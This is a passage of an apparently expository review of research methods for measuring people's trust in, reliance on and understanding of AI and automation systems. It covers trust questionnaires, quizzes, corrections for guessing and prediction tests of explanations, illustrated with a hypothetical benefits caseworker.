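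The aviators used the helper about equally at 70 and 90 per cent accuracy. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both versions good enough. The researchers varied accuracy by changing how quickly the helper responded and how closely it kept to its targets, so the less accurate version may not have looked wrong. A 10 per cent increase in use was also associated with about one more point on the task score, so even aviators who doubted the helper had a reason to leave it on.

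The simulator also removed the danger of a real crash, although the aviators had an obvious choice. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, proposed that trust mediates an effect on behaviour only when people face both an obvious choice and some risk.

### What 17 people can show

With 17 people, a simple correlation must reach about 0.48 to be significant. Even if trust and use had a correlation of zero in this sample, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.48 and 0.48. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would find a significant result only about one time in five.

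The one significant finding about trust was barely significant. Its test statistic corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49, and the estimate of 1.38 points has a plausible range of 0.02 to 2.74. In the report, beliefs predicted each other but did not predict behaviour. That difference could arise because one correlation was just above the significance threshold and others were somewhat below it.

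Ranes and colleagues used a more efficient method than a simple correlation. Their models included all four trials from each aviator and allowed for different starting levels. The extra trials help to detect changes within a person, but general trust still has only 17 values. The researchers published no effect sizes for trust as a predictor of use, so readers can't tell whether the relation was near zero or was moderate but the study was too small to confirm it. They conclude that there is a "belief-behavior gap", but it is safer to conclude that their study did not find a link.

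### How inconsistent scores weaken a correlation

A correlation also shrinks when the scores are inconsistent. In this context, a score is consistent if measuring the same people again would put them in much the same order. The expected loss, called attenuation, follows a formula:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(consistency of the first score × consistency of the second)

Suppose trust and use truly correlate at 0.5, and the trust questionnaire has a consistency of 0.94 while the measure of use has a consistency of 0.4. The square root of the product of the two consistencies is 0.61, so the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × 0.61, or 0.31. A researcher would need around 80 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

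The figure of 0.4 is only an illustration, because Ranes and colleagues did not report how consistent their measures were. But low values are common for measures of behaviour. *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?* describes research with about 1,500 people in which behavioural tests of risk-taking gave less repeatable scores than questionnaires. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain that experimenters favour tasks that affect nearly everybody in the same way, and that such tasks can be bad for ranking people because they leave few stable differences between individuals. *Reliability and statistical power* gives the example of naming the ink colour of a word. Almost everyone is slower to say "blue" when the word "red" is printed in blue, but the size of a person's delay often changes from one test to the next.

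Something similar may have happened with resource management in the simulator. The aviators delegated it in 59 of 68 cases, which left little variation in behaviour for trust to predict.

Weak links between questionnaires and behaviour also appear outside research on trust. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites an analysis of many studies in which people's ratings of their own self-control correlated at only 0.10 on average with laboratory tasks meant to measure related abilities.

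### Twenty-five correlations

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed a larger body of evidence, from studies that measured both trust and what they call dependence, meaning that people followed a system's advice or switched it on. The average correlation across people was low. Patton's (2023) dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, includes a review of the same question and lists 25 correlations, which average 0.15 and range from −0.23 to 0.71. At 0.15, trust accounts for about 2 per cent of the differences in use.

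The average correlation is approximate. The dissertation gives 0.15 in one place and 0.13 in another, and weighting the listed correlations by sample size gives 0.17. Several of the correlations also come from the same participants. The 0.71 comes from an experiment with six people, while the two correlations from a sample of 360 are 0.30 and 0.09. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a newer study of conversational AI, found a similarly weak relation, with a coefficient of 0.21 for trust in the AI's competence as a predictor of reliance.

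Attenuation can't plausibly have reduced a strong correlation to these figures. With the consistencies from the example above, an observed correlation of 0.15 would imply a true correlation of 0.24. For the true correlation to be 0.5, the behavioural scores would need a consistency of only about 0.1, which would make them almost random.

If the true correlation between trust ratings and use is about 0.15, the aviator study, with 17 people, had only about a one in twelve chance of finding a significant result. A researcher would need about 350 people for a good chance. The aviators' results are consistent with a weak relation, but also with a moderate one or none.

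Patton's experiments suggest one reason trust alone predicts so little. In simulated warehouse work and in a task that involved spotting hostile ships, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. Two aviators could therefore give the automation the same trust rating, but the one who was sure of his own tracking would keep doing it manually.

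Trust and use are more closely linked when researchers change the system. Patton and Wickens found that both rose as automation became more reliable, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. Suppose Marta's office installs a better program and the average trust rating rises by 20 per cent. If the same pattern held, use would rise by about 10 per cent, so a manager who looked only at the survey would overestimate the change in use. The caseworker who trusts the program most may still not be the one who accepts the most recommendations, because average trust and average use can rise together even when individuals rank differently on each.

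### Changes within one person

The figure of 0.15 comes from comparing people with each other, so it doesn't show what happens when one person's trust rises or falls. Suppose Marta's trust drops from 6 to 4 after a bad week, and she accepts 70 per cent of the program's recommendations instead of 80. A colleague with twice as many files drops from 3 to 1 in trust and from 90 per cent to 80 in acceptance. Trust and acceptance fall together for each caseworker, but the less trusting one accepts a larger share both before and after the drop.

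The correlation within people can differ greatly from the correlation between people. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, illustrate this with invented data from ten people, each measured five times. The correlation within people is 0.96, but the correlation between the ten people's averages is 0.13. To calculate the correlation within people, a researcher subtracts each person's average from their scores and correlates what is left. Researchers can also study the changes directly. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, the memory experiment with 40 rounds, the researchers subtracted each trust rating from the next, giving 39 changes per person.

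Combining groups can mislead in the same way as combining people. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a pattern reverses once the groups are separated. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI fact-checking, reports an overall correlation of 0.425 between trust and agreement with the AI, but negative correlations in each of three groups that saw different explanations or none (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). For all of these figures to be right, differences between the groups would have to account for about half of the variation in both trust and agreement. That would be a large effect for a change in explanations, so a reporting error seems more likely, although *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* repeats the figures. Until someone resolves the conflict, neither the positive correlation nor the negative ones are good evidence.

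#### From one decision to the next

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested whether trust after one decision predicts acceptance of advice on the next. For each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned which answer was right and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Two groups of 30 lay people answered school science questions with different versions of the AI, and 20 doctors diagnosed fictional patients.

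The researchers looked only at problems where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. They grouped these by the person's latest trust rating and calculated how often people switched to the AI's answer at each rating. The correlation between trust rating and switching rate was between 0.80 and 0.95.

This figure isn't comparable with 0.15. It looks far stronger because averaging the decisions at each level removes most of the variation. Suppose people switch 30 per cent of the time when their trust is 0, 34 per cent when it is 1, and so on up to 70 per cent when it is 10. The correlation between the eleven trust levels and the eleven rates is 1. If all levels are equally common, the correlation between trust and individual decisions whether to switch is only 0.25.

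The study also combines decisions from different people. Someone who always rates their trust at 9 contributes decisions only at that level, while someone whose trust rises and falls contributes at several. The pattern could therefore arise because more trusting people accept more advice, because each person accepts more when their own trust is high, or both. Subtracting each person's average trust rating from their individual ratings would help to separate these explanations.

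#### Drivers and coloured squares

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, compared the same 40 people on two drives in a simulated self-driving car, where they could watch videos. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. In the second, it rained heavily, the car occasionally swerved towards the lane marking, and the drivers believed that half their pay depended on how well they drove. Average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8 out of 7, the average number of times they took over the controls rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and they spent less time looking at the videos.

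Trust and use clearly changed together, but this doesn't prove that lower trust made the drivers take over, because rain and swerving could have caused both. The averages also don't show whether the drivers who lost the most trust took over most often. Everyone had the risky drive second, so the order could have affected the results, though the researchers argue that practice would normally have increased trust and use.

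People's use of automation can also change while their trust ratings stay the same. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed data from 80 people who judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares. After answering, they saw an automated recommendation and could change their answer. For half of them, the aid improved from 50 to 100 per cent accuracy over 300 trials, and for the other half it got worse by the same amount. People with the improving aid became somewhat more likely to switch to its answer, and people with the worsening aid became less likely. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was. Participants rated their trust every ten trials, and the ratings stayed flat in both groups.

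People may have switched more often with a better aid without forming any opinion of it. When an accurate aid contradicts someone, that person has usually made a mistake and may already have been unsure. An inaccurate aid more often contradicts someone who saw the colour clearly. The participants in this experiment also got no feedback on their performance, while those in *Adjust for Trust* learned the right answer every time. Trust ratings are unlikely to follow a system's performance if people can't tell how well it is doing. Many overseers can't tell, including Marta, who rarely learns whether a refusal was justified.

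### Reasons to keep measuring trust

When someone has to catch a system's errors, how closely they watch it matters at least as much as how often they use it. In Patton's review, trust correlated at −0.31 with looking at the automation, about twice as strong as its correlation with use, but this average comes from only two studies, one of 35 people and one of six. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and also found that people looked at the automation less often when they trusted its performance more. Trust in how it worked or in its designers' purpose showed no such relation. A high trust rating may therefore be a reason to check whether an overseer is still watching the system.

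Trust ratings can also show when someone needs help. Srinivasan and Thomason gave people reasons why the AI might be wrong, but only when their latest trust rating was above 8. At those moments, acceptance of wrong advice fell by 10 to 23 per cent. Showing the reasons every time was less helpful. The researchers also tried to avoid asking for ratings by estimating trust from records of people's interactions with the AI, but the estimates were not accurate enough.

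People who use a system equally may also experience it very differently. Patton argues that an operator who must use a system she distrusts may suffer more stress and keep checking it, which takes attention from her other tasks. A usage log alone would not distinguish her from a colleague who uses the system as much but is comfortable with it.

Ranes and colleagues conclude from their results that future measures of trust should capture behaviour instead of belief, and they call delegation, compliance and reliance "behavioral trust". But their aviators followed more prompts when they were busier, and someone who hands over a job because he can't keep up may think no better of the helper than before. Researchers who recorded this as trust would mistake overwork for trust. The log also counted the time the helper was on regardless of how well it was doing the job, so a high figure could mean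 good use of a capable system or a failure to step in.

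## Testing understanding with questions: a fairness tool and a speech translator

Usage logs can't show whether people know a system's limits, so researchers ask people to rate their own understanding or give them a quiz. The two methods often give different results. For oversight, the most useful questions are about where a system tends to fail. Studies of a speech translator and a bicycle rental forecast suggest that people learn some of this but miss much of it.

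### Rating one's own understanding

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues published the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). It is for research on explainable AI, which comes with an account of how it works or why it gave a particular output. They define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system. People rate eight statements from 1 to 5, including that the explanation seems complete, has enough detail and lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to. Researchers still use the scale. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) includes all eight statements, and *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) uses a German translation.

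The original evidence for the scale is thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary. They turned the answers into an index of agreement from −1 to 1 and cite 0.50 as the lowest acceptable average. The average was 0.60 among the computer scientists but only 0.43 among the participants with doctorates. Many participants found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, so the researchers dropped it. It was the only statement for which agreement meant dissatisfaction, so the final scale can't offset people's tendency to agree with statements regardless of content.

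The paper reports an alpha of 0.86 without stating whose answers it comes from. Up to that point, it describes only the 35 experts as respondents, and they judged whether statements belonged on the questionnaire rather than rating an explanation. If the figure comes from them, it doesn't show how consistently users answer.

Hoffman and colleagues then had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But the scale's eight statements, worth at most 5 points each, can't total more than 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version.

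In one of the bad explanations the researchers wrote, a computer forecasts a hurricane's path by looking up the paths that earlier storms took from the same starting point. Forecasting computers actually divide the atmosphere into small regions and calculate how each affects its neighbours. A reader who doesn't know this could find the false explanation clear, complete and satisfying.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether people are less satisfied with an explanation that tells them nothing. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to claim a US state pension in ten practice cases. After each case, one group read a real reason, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. A second group read an empty reason, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money. A third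 group saw only the correct answer.

On a later test without help, people who had read real reasons missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for those who had read empty ones. But the two groups' satisfaction with the program that explained the answers differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale. Two of the three statements used to measure satisfaction were about enjoyment, so the result may not carry over to the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. People who did better on the test also rated the explanations as more helpful, but they had just seen their errors, so they may have been rating how well the test had gone.

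Questionnaires that score satisfaction and understanding separately may be measuring the same thing. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake review detection, found a correlation of about 0.99 between satisfaction and perceived understandability among 166 people. The researchers kept both scores because they considered the concepts distinct, but their data do not support separating them.

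### Feeling able to predict a system

A newer, more specific questionnaire, presented in *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), measures how well people feel they can predict what a system will do. People rate six statements from 1 to 7, and the ratings are averaged. Two statements are about whether the person has seen enough of the system, two about whether it behaves consistently and has discernible reasons, and two about its overall predictability.

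Schuff and colleagues developed their scale more carefully than Hoffman and colleagues developed theirs. They began with 60 statements and removed those that six experts found irrelevant or unclear. They then asked 25 online workers to answer the remaining statements and either paraphrase them or talk through their answers, which exposed further ambiguities. Finally, 200 people rated twelve statements after watching an invented system sort coloured shapes into two classes. The system had five versions, some more predictable than others, and the differences between them accounted for 25 per cent of the variation in ratings.

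Alpha for the final six statements was 0.96, high enough to raise Tavakol and Dennick's concern about asking the same question in different words. For example, "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" is hard to distinguish from another statement about knowing the system's likely responses based on its past ones.

The researchers then compared the ratings with a prediction test. Another 200 people saw 20 short restaurant reviews that a simple program had labelled as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. The program handled negation badly, so it labelled "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants predicted its labels for new sentences and then filled in the questionnaire. Their ratings were almost unrelated to the number of correct predictions, with a correlation of 0.05. The same ratings correlated at 0.86 with another questionnaire about how transparent,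 understandable and predictable a system seems, and at 0.56 with a trust questionnaire.

Ratings and test results also changed under different conditions. For 50 of the participants, the researchers added random noise to the word scores, which made the program less predictable. These people predicted its labels less accurately but didn't rate it as significantly less predictable. Other participants saw how much each word had counted, either as a heatmap over the text or as a bar chart. The displays contained the same information and neither improved predictions, but people who saw heatmaps gave higher ratings than those who saw bar charts.

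Schuff and colleagues suggest that people judged the reviews themselves and mistook that ability for knowledge of the program. They couldn't do this with the coloured shapes, because they had no opinion of their own about whether a blue circle belongs in class A. Marta could make the same mistake. She knows the benefit rules well, so when she can quickly tell how an application should turn out, she may feel that she knows what the program will recommend.

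The paper also says the ratings predict who will make correct predictions, which seems to contradict the correlation of 0.05. This result comes from a statistical model that holds trust and several other factors constant. Among people with the same level of trust, those who felt better able to predict the program were somewhat better at it. But people who trusted the program more tended to rate it as more predictable and make worse predictions, which roughly cancels out this relationship when trust is left out of the model. An office that collected only the predictability ratings would learn almost nothing about who could predict its system.

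### A quiz about fairness

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a dashboard they built to show whether software that suggests vacancies to job seekers treats groups of people equally. It displays four measures of fairness and combines them into an overall score, using weights that users choose. One measure, the impact ratio, is a group's rate of suggestions divided by the rate for the most favoured group. If the software suggests a job to 10 per cent of men and 7.5 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Another, consistency, measures whether similar candidates get the same result.

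The researchers invented the 10,000 candidates in the data and built in biases, for example by giving women two fewer skills on average, so they knew what a careful user should find. They had no validated test of whether people understand fairness measures, so they wrote a nine-question quiz.

| Kind of question | Number | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2 | 2 | What does an impact ratio of 0.75 mean? |
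| Simulation | 4 | 4.5 | What happens to the overall score if one measure gets worse? |
| Articulation | 3 | 6 | What does the 78% on this screen mean, and where does it come from? |

The simulation questions are a small prediction test, and the articulation questions ask for an explanation in the person's own words. The researchers scored written answers against a list of expected ideas. An answer about the 78 per cent received half a point for each of four ideas: that it indicates overall fairness, that higher is better, that it includes all four measures and that the measures have weights. They deducted half a point for a false statement. Two researchers scored a tenth of the written answers separately and agreed well (0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and one of them then scored the rest.

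The total depends on what the researchers chose to reward. Almost half the points are for written explanations, which favours people who write readily and confidently. One participant gave insightful answers elsewhere but lost points by writing that they weren't sure how to do a matching task. Because 72 per cent of the points involve the overall score, someone who understood each measure but not the weighting would do badly.

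The participants were 35 human resources staff and 35 job seekers. They took the quiz after a tutorial, used the dashboard for about 17 minutes, then took the quiz again. The median score rose from 40 to 43 per cent. Some of this small gain may come from seeing the same questions twice. The human resources staff did no better than the job seekers.

#### What people thought they understood

Participants also rated their understanding on four statements that closely match part of Madsen and Gregor's 2000 trust questionnaire. One statement is that the participant knows how to use the system even though she doesn't understand exactly how it works. Strongly agreeing with it raises her understanding score, even though she is reporting that she lacks that understanding.

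The ratings correlated at only 0.26 with the quiz results. They correlated more strongly (0.51) with how comfortable people had earlier said they were with fairness measures, but that comfort had little relation to the quiz results (0.20). If a company chose its fairness reviewers by asking who was comfortable with such statistics, the reviewers would be confident, but this study gives little reason to expect them to be well informed.

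The same mismatch appeared for one page of the dashboard, a diagram of how candidates' characteristics influence each other. Seven people called it the most helpful part, but only two of them used it for its intended task, and two others misread such a diagram in the quiz. Five people read the diagram correctly even though they said it was hard to interpret.

#### Who found the bias

In one task, participants chose a characteristic, such as age or gender, and named the group that the software treated worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 answered correctly. Neither their quiz results nor their ratings of their own understanding predicted success. Those who succeeded tended to be younger and to have spent longer on the task.

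The dashboard colours each group's scores to show good and bad, so a user can find the worst group without knowing what the scores mean. Understanding could therefore still be useful for oversight. Half of the 28 unsuccessful participants gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and some of them may have looked at the right numbers. Verheyden and colleagues expect understanding to matter more when people must weigh one measure against another or justify a choice. They did not test this, so there is no evidence yet that quiz scores predict what an overseer does.

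### Why multiple choice flatters people

In the quiz, participants answered a multiple-choice question about the impact ratio and then had to explain the term. Before using the dashboard, 40 of the 70 participants chose the correct option, 26 chose a wrong one and 4 chose "I don't know". Of the 40 who were correct, 16 scored nothing for their explanation, even though they could still see the earlier question and would have received half a mark for copying from it that the measure concerns groups.

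People can recognise a correct answer they couldn't have produced, or they can guess. Some clearly guessed here, even though they could choose "I don't know". Four people wrote in response to the second question that they didn't know what the impact ratio was, but only one of them had chosen "I don't know" for the first.

Test designers have a standard correction for guessing. If each question has *k* options, then

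corrected score = right answers − wrong answers / (*k* − 1)

Someone who guesses at random among five options will, on average, be wrong four times for every time she is right. Four wrong answers therefore suggest about one lucky guess, so the formula subtracts one point for every four wrong answers. On a test of ten five-option questions, a person with 6 right and 4 wrong gets 6 − 4/4 = 5. A person who guesses on every question can expect 2 right and 8 wrong, which gives 0. If Marta's ten questions had five options each, her 8 would become 7.5. Blank answers and "I don't know" count as neither right nor wrong.

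The formula works well for the question on the impact ratio. That question had four real options, so the corrected number of people who knew the answer is 40 − 26/3, or about 31. This lowers the result from 57 to 45 per cent, close to the average mark of 47 per cent for the written explanations.

But the formula can't identify which answers were lucky. Some people also did well on one version of the question and badly on the other. Of the 30 who failed the multiple-choice version, 11 gained full marks for their explanation. They may have known that the ratio compares a group with the most favoured one but misread what 0.75 means.

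The formula also assumes that every wrong answer is a blind guess. A person who can rule out two of five options will guess right more often than the formula assumes, so it subtracts too little. If a wrong answer comes from a firm but false belief, the formula subtracts too much. When everyone answers every question, the correction lowers scores but doesn't change how people rank. It is most useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options, or for estimating how much people know.

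### Knowing where a translator fails

A quiz about how a system works may not reveal whether a person knows when to doubt it. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking people to imagine situations where the system would make a bad decision. Researchers can also let people act on their expectations and observe which outputs they choose to check.

Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, did this with a system that turns spoken French into written English. In each of 16 rounds, participants could hear a short French passage and read its translation, along with a multiple-choice question about the passage. They decided which sentences, if any, to send to a professional for re-translation. A second AI then answered the question from the resulting text. Because participants didn't answer the question themselves, they couldn't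 make up for a bad translation with general knowledge.

The researchers selected 11 passages in which a translation error led the second AI to a wrong answer and 5 in which the translation was good enough. Each round was worth up to 12 points. Participants lost points in proportion to the share of sentences they sent for re-translation, so sending one sentence out of four left 9 points and sending all four left none. They lost 6 points for missing an error that led to a wrong answer. They also took notes on the kinds of mistakes they noticed. Each participant received $10 for a session of up to 40 minutes, and the paper doesn't mention converting points into money.

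The scoring affects what counts as a good decision. Suppose a participant doubts one sentence out of four and is sure of the rest. If she sends it for re-translation, she gets 9 points. If she keeps it, she gets 12 when it is fine and loses 6 when it contains a critical error. Sending it is the better choice if she thinks the chance of such an error is above one in six. A request for re-translation therefore doesn't mean she believes the sentence is wrong, and her score reflects both what she knows about the translator and how well she weighs possible gains and losses.

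Participants worked in three groups of 15. One group had no extra help, one saw a transcript of the French as the system had heard it, and one saw likely errors highlighted. In the table, the first two rows follow from the rules of the game, and the others show the groups' averages.

| Strategy or group | Questions answered correctly | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| Never re-translate | 31% | −6 |
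| Always re-translate everything | 100% | 0 |
| No extra help | 65% | 46.9 |
| Transcript | 68% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70% | 38.5 |

The group with highlighted errors had the most correct answers but the fewest points, because its members often sent any sentence with a highlight. A researcher who counted only correct answers would conclude that highlighting had taught people the most about the translator. The differences between groups are uncertain, since each had only 15 members with varying levels of French. Transcripts clearly helped intermediate speakers, but the five fluent speakers with a transcript averaged 54 points, while the five without help averaged 71.

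#### Which errors people learned to spot

Scores rose over the 16 rounds among people with fluent or intermediate French. Those with only basic French improved little and tended to send more sentences as the game went on. Han and colleagues also compared four sources of error by tracking how far people fell short of the best possible score. People improved fastest on incomplete or unnatural sentences and on errors from noisy or similar-sounding speech. They changed least on rare words and names, although those with basic or intermediate French did relatively well on these from the start.

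Participants had the most trouble with errors related to the topic. Most of the faulty passages were about sport and most of the others were about science, so topic would have been a useful clue. Participants knew the passages would come from these two fields but made little use of the difference.

This is a problem for overseers like Marta. Anyone reading a translation can take an awkward sentence as a warning, but her program only recommends approving or refusing, and a wrong recommendation looks the same as a right one. She has to recognise the kinds of application the program gets wrong, which is closer to noticing that a translator struggles with sport. The game also gave people an unusually good chance to learn, because 11 of 16 passages contained a critical error, compared with the one in ten that Marta faces.

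### Three scores for the same people

The speech translation game tests knowledge of errors and decisions about what to do together. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) measured them separately in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* They asked 42 people to forecast hourly bicycle rentals from details such as temperature, wind and time of day. Participants could see a computer model's forecast and charts of how each detail had affected it. The researchers had trained the model on too little data, so it had learned some implausible patterns, such as more rentals in high winds.

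Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model forecast badly, and learned the true number of rentals after each. Depending on their group, they could get help with the charts from an AI chatbot or a page of written questions and answers. They then made new forecasts without help or feedback. They also answered eight multiple-choice questions about how the model behaved, and eight in which they picked the range of values, such as wind speeds, where the model was most wrong. Participants received a base payment of £7.46, plus up to £8 for accurate forecasts in the final round.

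In the forecasting task, people saw the model's forecast and tried to get closer to the truth, so the task didn't test whether they could predict the system's output. Their forecasts were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model's. But they could have improved on the model using common sense, such as knowing that strong wind puts people off cycling. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate such general knowledge from an understanding of the model.

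The quiz results were more modest. People answered 48 per cent of the questions about the model's behaviour correctly and 33 per cent of those about its errors. The first set had five options per question and the second had six, so the raw figures aren't quite comparable. After correction for guessing, they fall to about 35 and 20 per cent. Participants knew less about the model's errors, which an overseer most needs to understand, even after a practice round designed to expose its weaknesses.

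All three scores were better than their baselines, which were the model's own accuracy for the forecasts and random guessing for the quizzes. The group with the chatbot did slightly better on both quizzes and slightly worse on the forecasts, but none of these differences was significant. Kruschel and colleagues published only averages, not correlations between the scores, so readers can't tell whether the people who knew where the model failed also corrected it best. Even if they had reported correlations, a sample of 42 could easily miss a modest one.

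## Scoring well without knowing the system: prediction tests of explanations

A person who understands a system should be able to predict what it will do, so researchers compare explanations by testing how well people predict the system's outputs after seeing them. If people predict better after seeing one kind of explanation than another, they probably learned more from the first. But people can also score well without understanding the system, either because they know the right answers to the cases or because the explanation reveals the output.

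### Two forms of the test

In a forward test, a person studies some cases with the system's outputs, then predicts its outputs for new cases. Marta might study 16 old applications with the program's recommendations, then predict whether it would recommend approving or refusing 16 new ones. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the program's recommendation, even if that recommendation is wrong.

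In a counterfactual test, the person sees a case and the system's output for it, then predicts the output for an altered version of the case. For example, Marta might be told that the program refused an applicant with irregular earnings and asked whether it would still refuse if the same income had arrived in equal monthly payments. The test is about what mattered in one decision, whereas a forward test covers the system's behaviour in general.

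### Five explanation methods and 32 students

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used both forms to measure how much explanations help. They tested two programs. One labelled film-review excerpts as positive or negative with 81 per cent accuracy. The other used facts such as age and occupation to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with 83 per cent accuracy.

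In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the true answers and the program's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new cases without looking back. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and repeated their predictions for the same new cases. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the outputs for altered cases, then did so again with explanations of the original outputs.

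The 32 students, some of whom took part twice, made 2,166 predictions. Before seeing explanations, they correctly predicted 63 per cent of the outputs for film reviews and 71 per cent for incomes. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell afterwards. The last two columns regroup the same predictions by type of test.

| Method | What the explanation shows | Reviews | Incomes | Forward | Counterfactual |
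|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The words or facts that counted most, with weights | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | A condition under which the output almost always stays the same | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | The most similar known case | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | Step-by-step changes that flip the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | A combination of the other four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

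Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME's 11.3-point gain for incomes (p = 0.014) and the prototype method's 9.5-point gain in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Both are uncertain. LIME's gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points, and among 20 comparisons we would expect one to reach significance by chance even if no method worked.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, because students answered the same questions both times. But in the forward test the students also saw the 16 examples again, which could have helped by itself. A group that studied the examples twice without explanations would have shown how much the repetition helped.

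One pair of reviews shows how an explanation can help. The program labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and an automatic edit changed the review to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME listed "funny" and "moment" as the main positive words. The edit kept both, which suggested the label would stay positive, and it did. Among students who saw LIME or the prototype, correct predictions rose from three of six to five of six.

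In another pair, Anchor's condition for the positive label on "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" was the presence of "bittersweet". The edit replaced that word with "teary", so the condition no longer applied and the explanation gave students no basis for predicting the new label. The label changed to negative. Only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were right after students had seen explanations of various kinds.

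#### Did ratings track the scores?

Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. LIME and the composite received the highest ratings for both programs, although the composite did not clearly improve students' predictions. The prototype method received the lowest rating for incomes.

Hase and Bansal then checked whether students were right more often in the counterfactual test when they had rated the explanation highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. For incomes, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. So they found no evidence that ratings track understanding, but they couldn't rule out a useful relation, since five points per step would be a substantial difference across the whole scale. The near-zero correlation that Schuff and colleagues found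 between ratings and predictions is stronger evidence that ratings don't track understanding.

### Knowing the answers instead of the system

Marta's program gets ten of 100 applications wrong, eight of them from the 20 self-employed applicants. Suppose Marta and a colleague both know the benefit rules well enough to decide every case correctly. Marta knows nothing about the program and predicts that it will always be right. Her colleague knows that it often makes mistakes with business income, and predicts that it will get every self-employed applicant wrong and everyone else right.

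| | Marta | Her colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 90 cases the program gets right | 90 | 78 |
| Matches on the 10 cases it gets wrong | 0 | 8 |
| Score on all 100 cases | 90% | 86% |
| Expected score on 10 right and 10 wrong cases | 50% | 83% |

On the full set, Marta outscores the colleague who knows where the program fails. On a set balanced between right and wrong outputs, she does no better than someone tossing a coin. The general formula is

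score = *p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *W*

where *p* is the share of test cases that the system gets right, *R* is the share of its right outputs that the person predicts, and *W* is the share of its wrong outputs that she predicts. For Marta, *R* is 1 and *W* is 0, so her score is simply *p*, the program's accuracy on the test cases.

Hase and Bansal balanced their forward test in this way. Without balancing, a student who ignored the program and judged every film review correctly would have scored about 81 per cent. In the counterfactual test, half the edits changed the output, so students couldn't do well by always repeating the original output.

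People tend to predict as Marta does. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) reports that people's predictions matched an image classifier's outputs more often when the classifier was right than when it was wrong. They projected their own beliefs onto the AI, expecting it to recognise what they recognised. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) develops this into a theory in which people start from what they would say and adjust it in light of the explanation. Such a theory is useful only if it predicts people's answers better than their prior beliefs alone would.

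Researchers can also count the two kinds of match separately. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of explanations for bird recognition, scores how often people matched the model's choice of species and how often they chose the true species. A person can identify the bird correctly and still fail to predict that the model will get it wrong. For an overseer, the most informative figure is *W*, which would be 0 for Marta and 80 per cent for her colleague.

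Balancing makes the test less like the job. Hase and Bansal made sure their students understood how they had balanced the cases, so the students knew to expect an error half the time. A person who is alert to errors in such a test may be less alert at work, where errors are rarer.

### Explanations that give the answer away

An explanation can contain the output people are supposed to predict. LIME's display included the program's output, so anyone who saw it next to a test case could have copied the answer. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that used the same cases for explanation and testing. They avoided the problem in the forward test by explaining only the study cases, and in the counterfactual test by explaining only the original case, whose output the students already knew.

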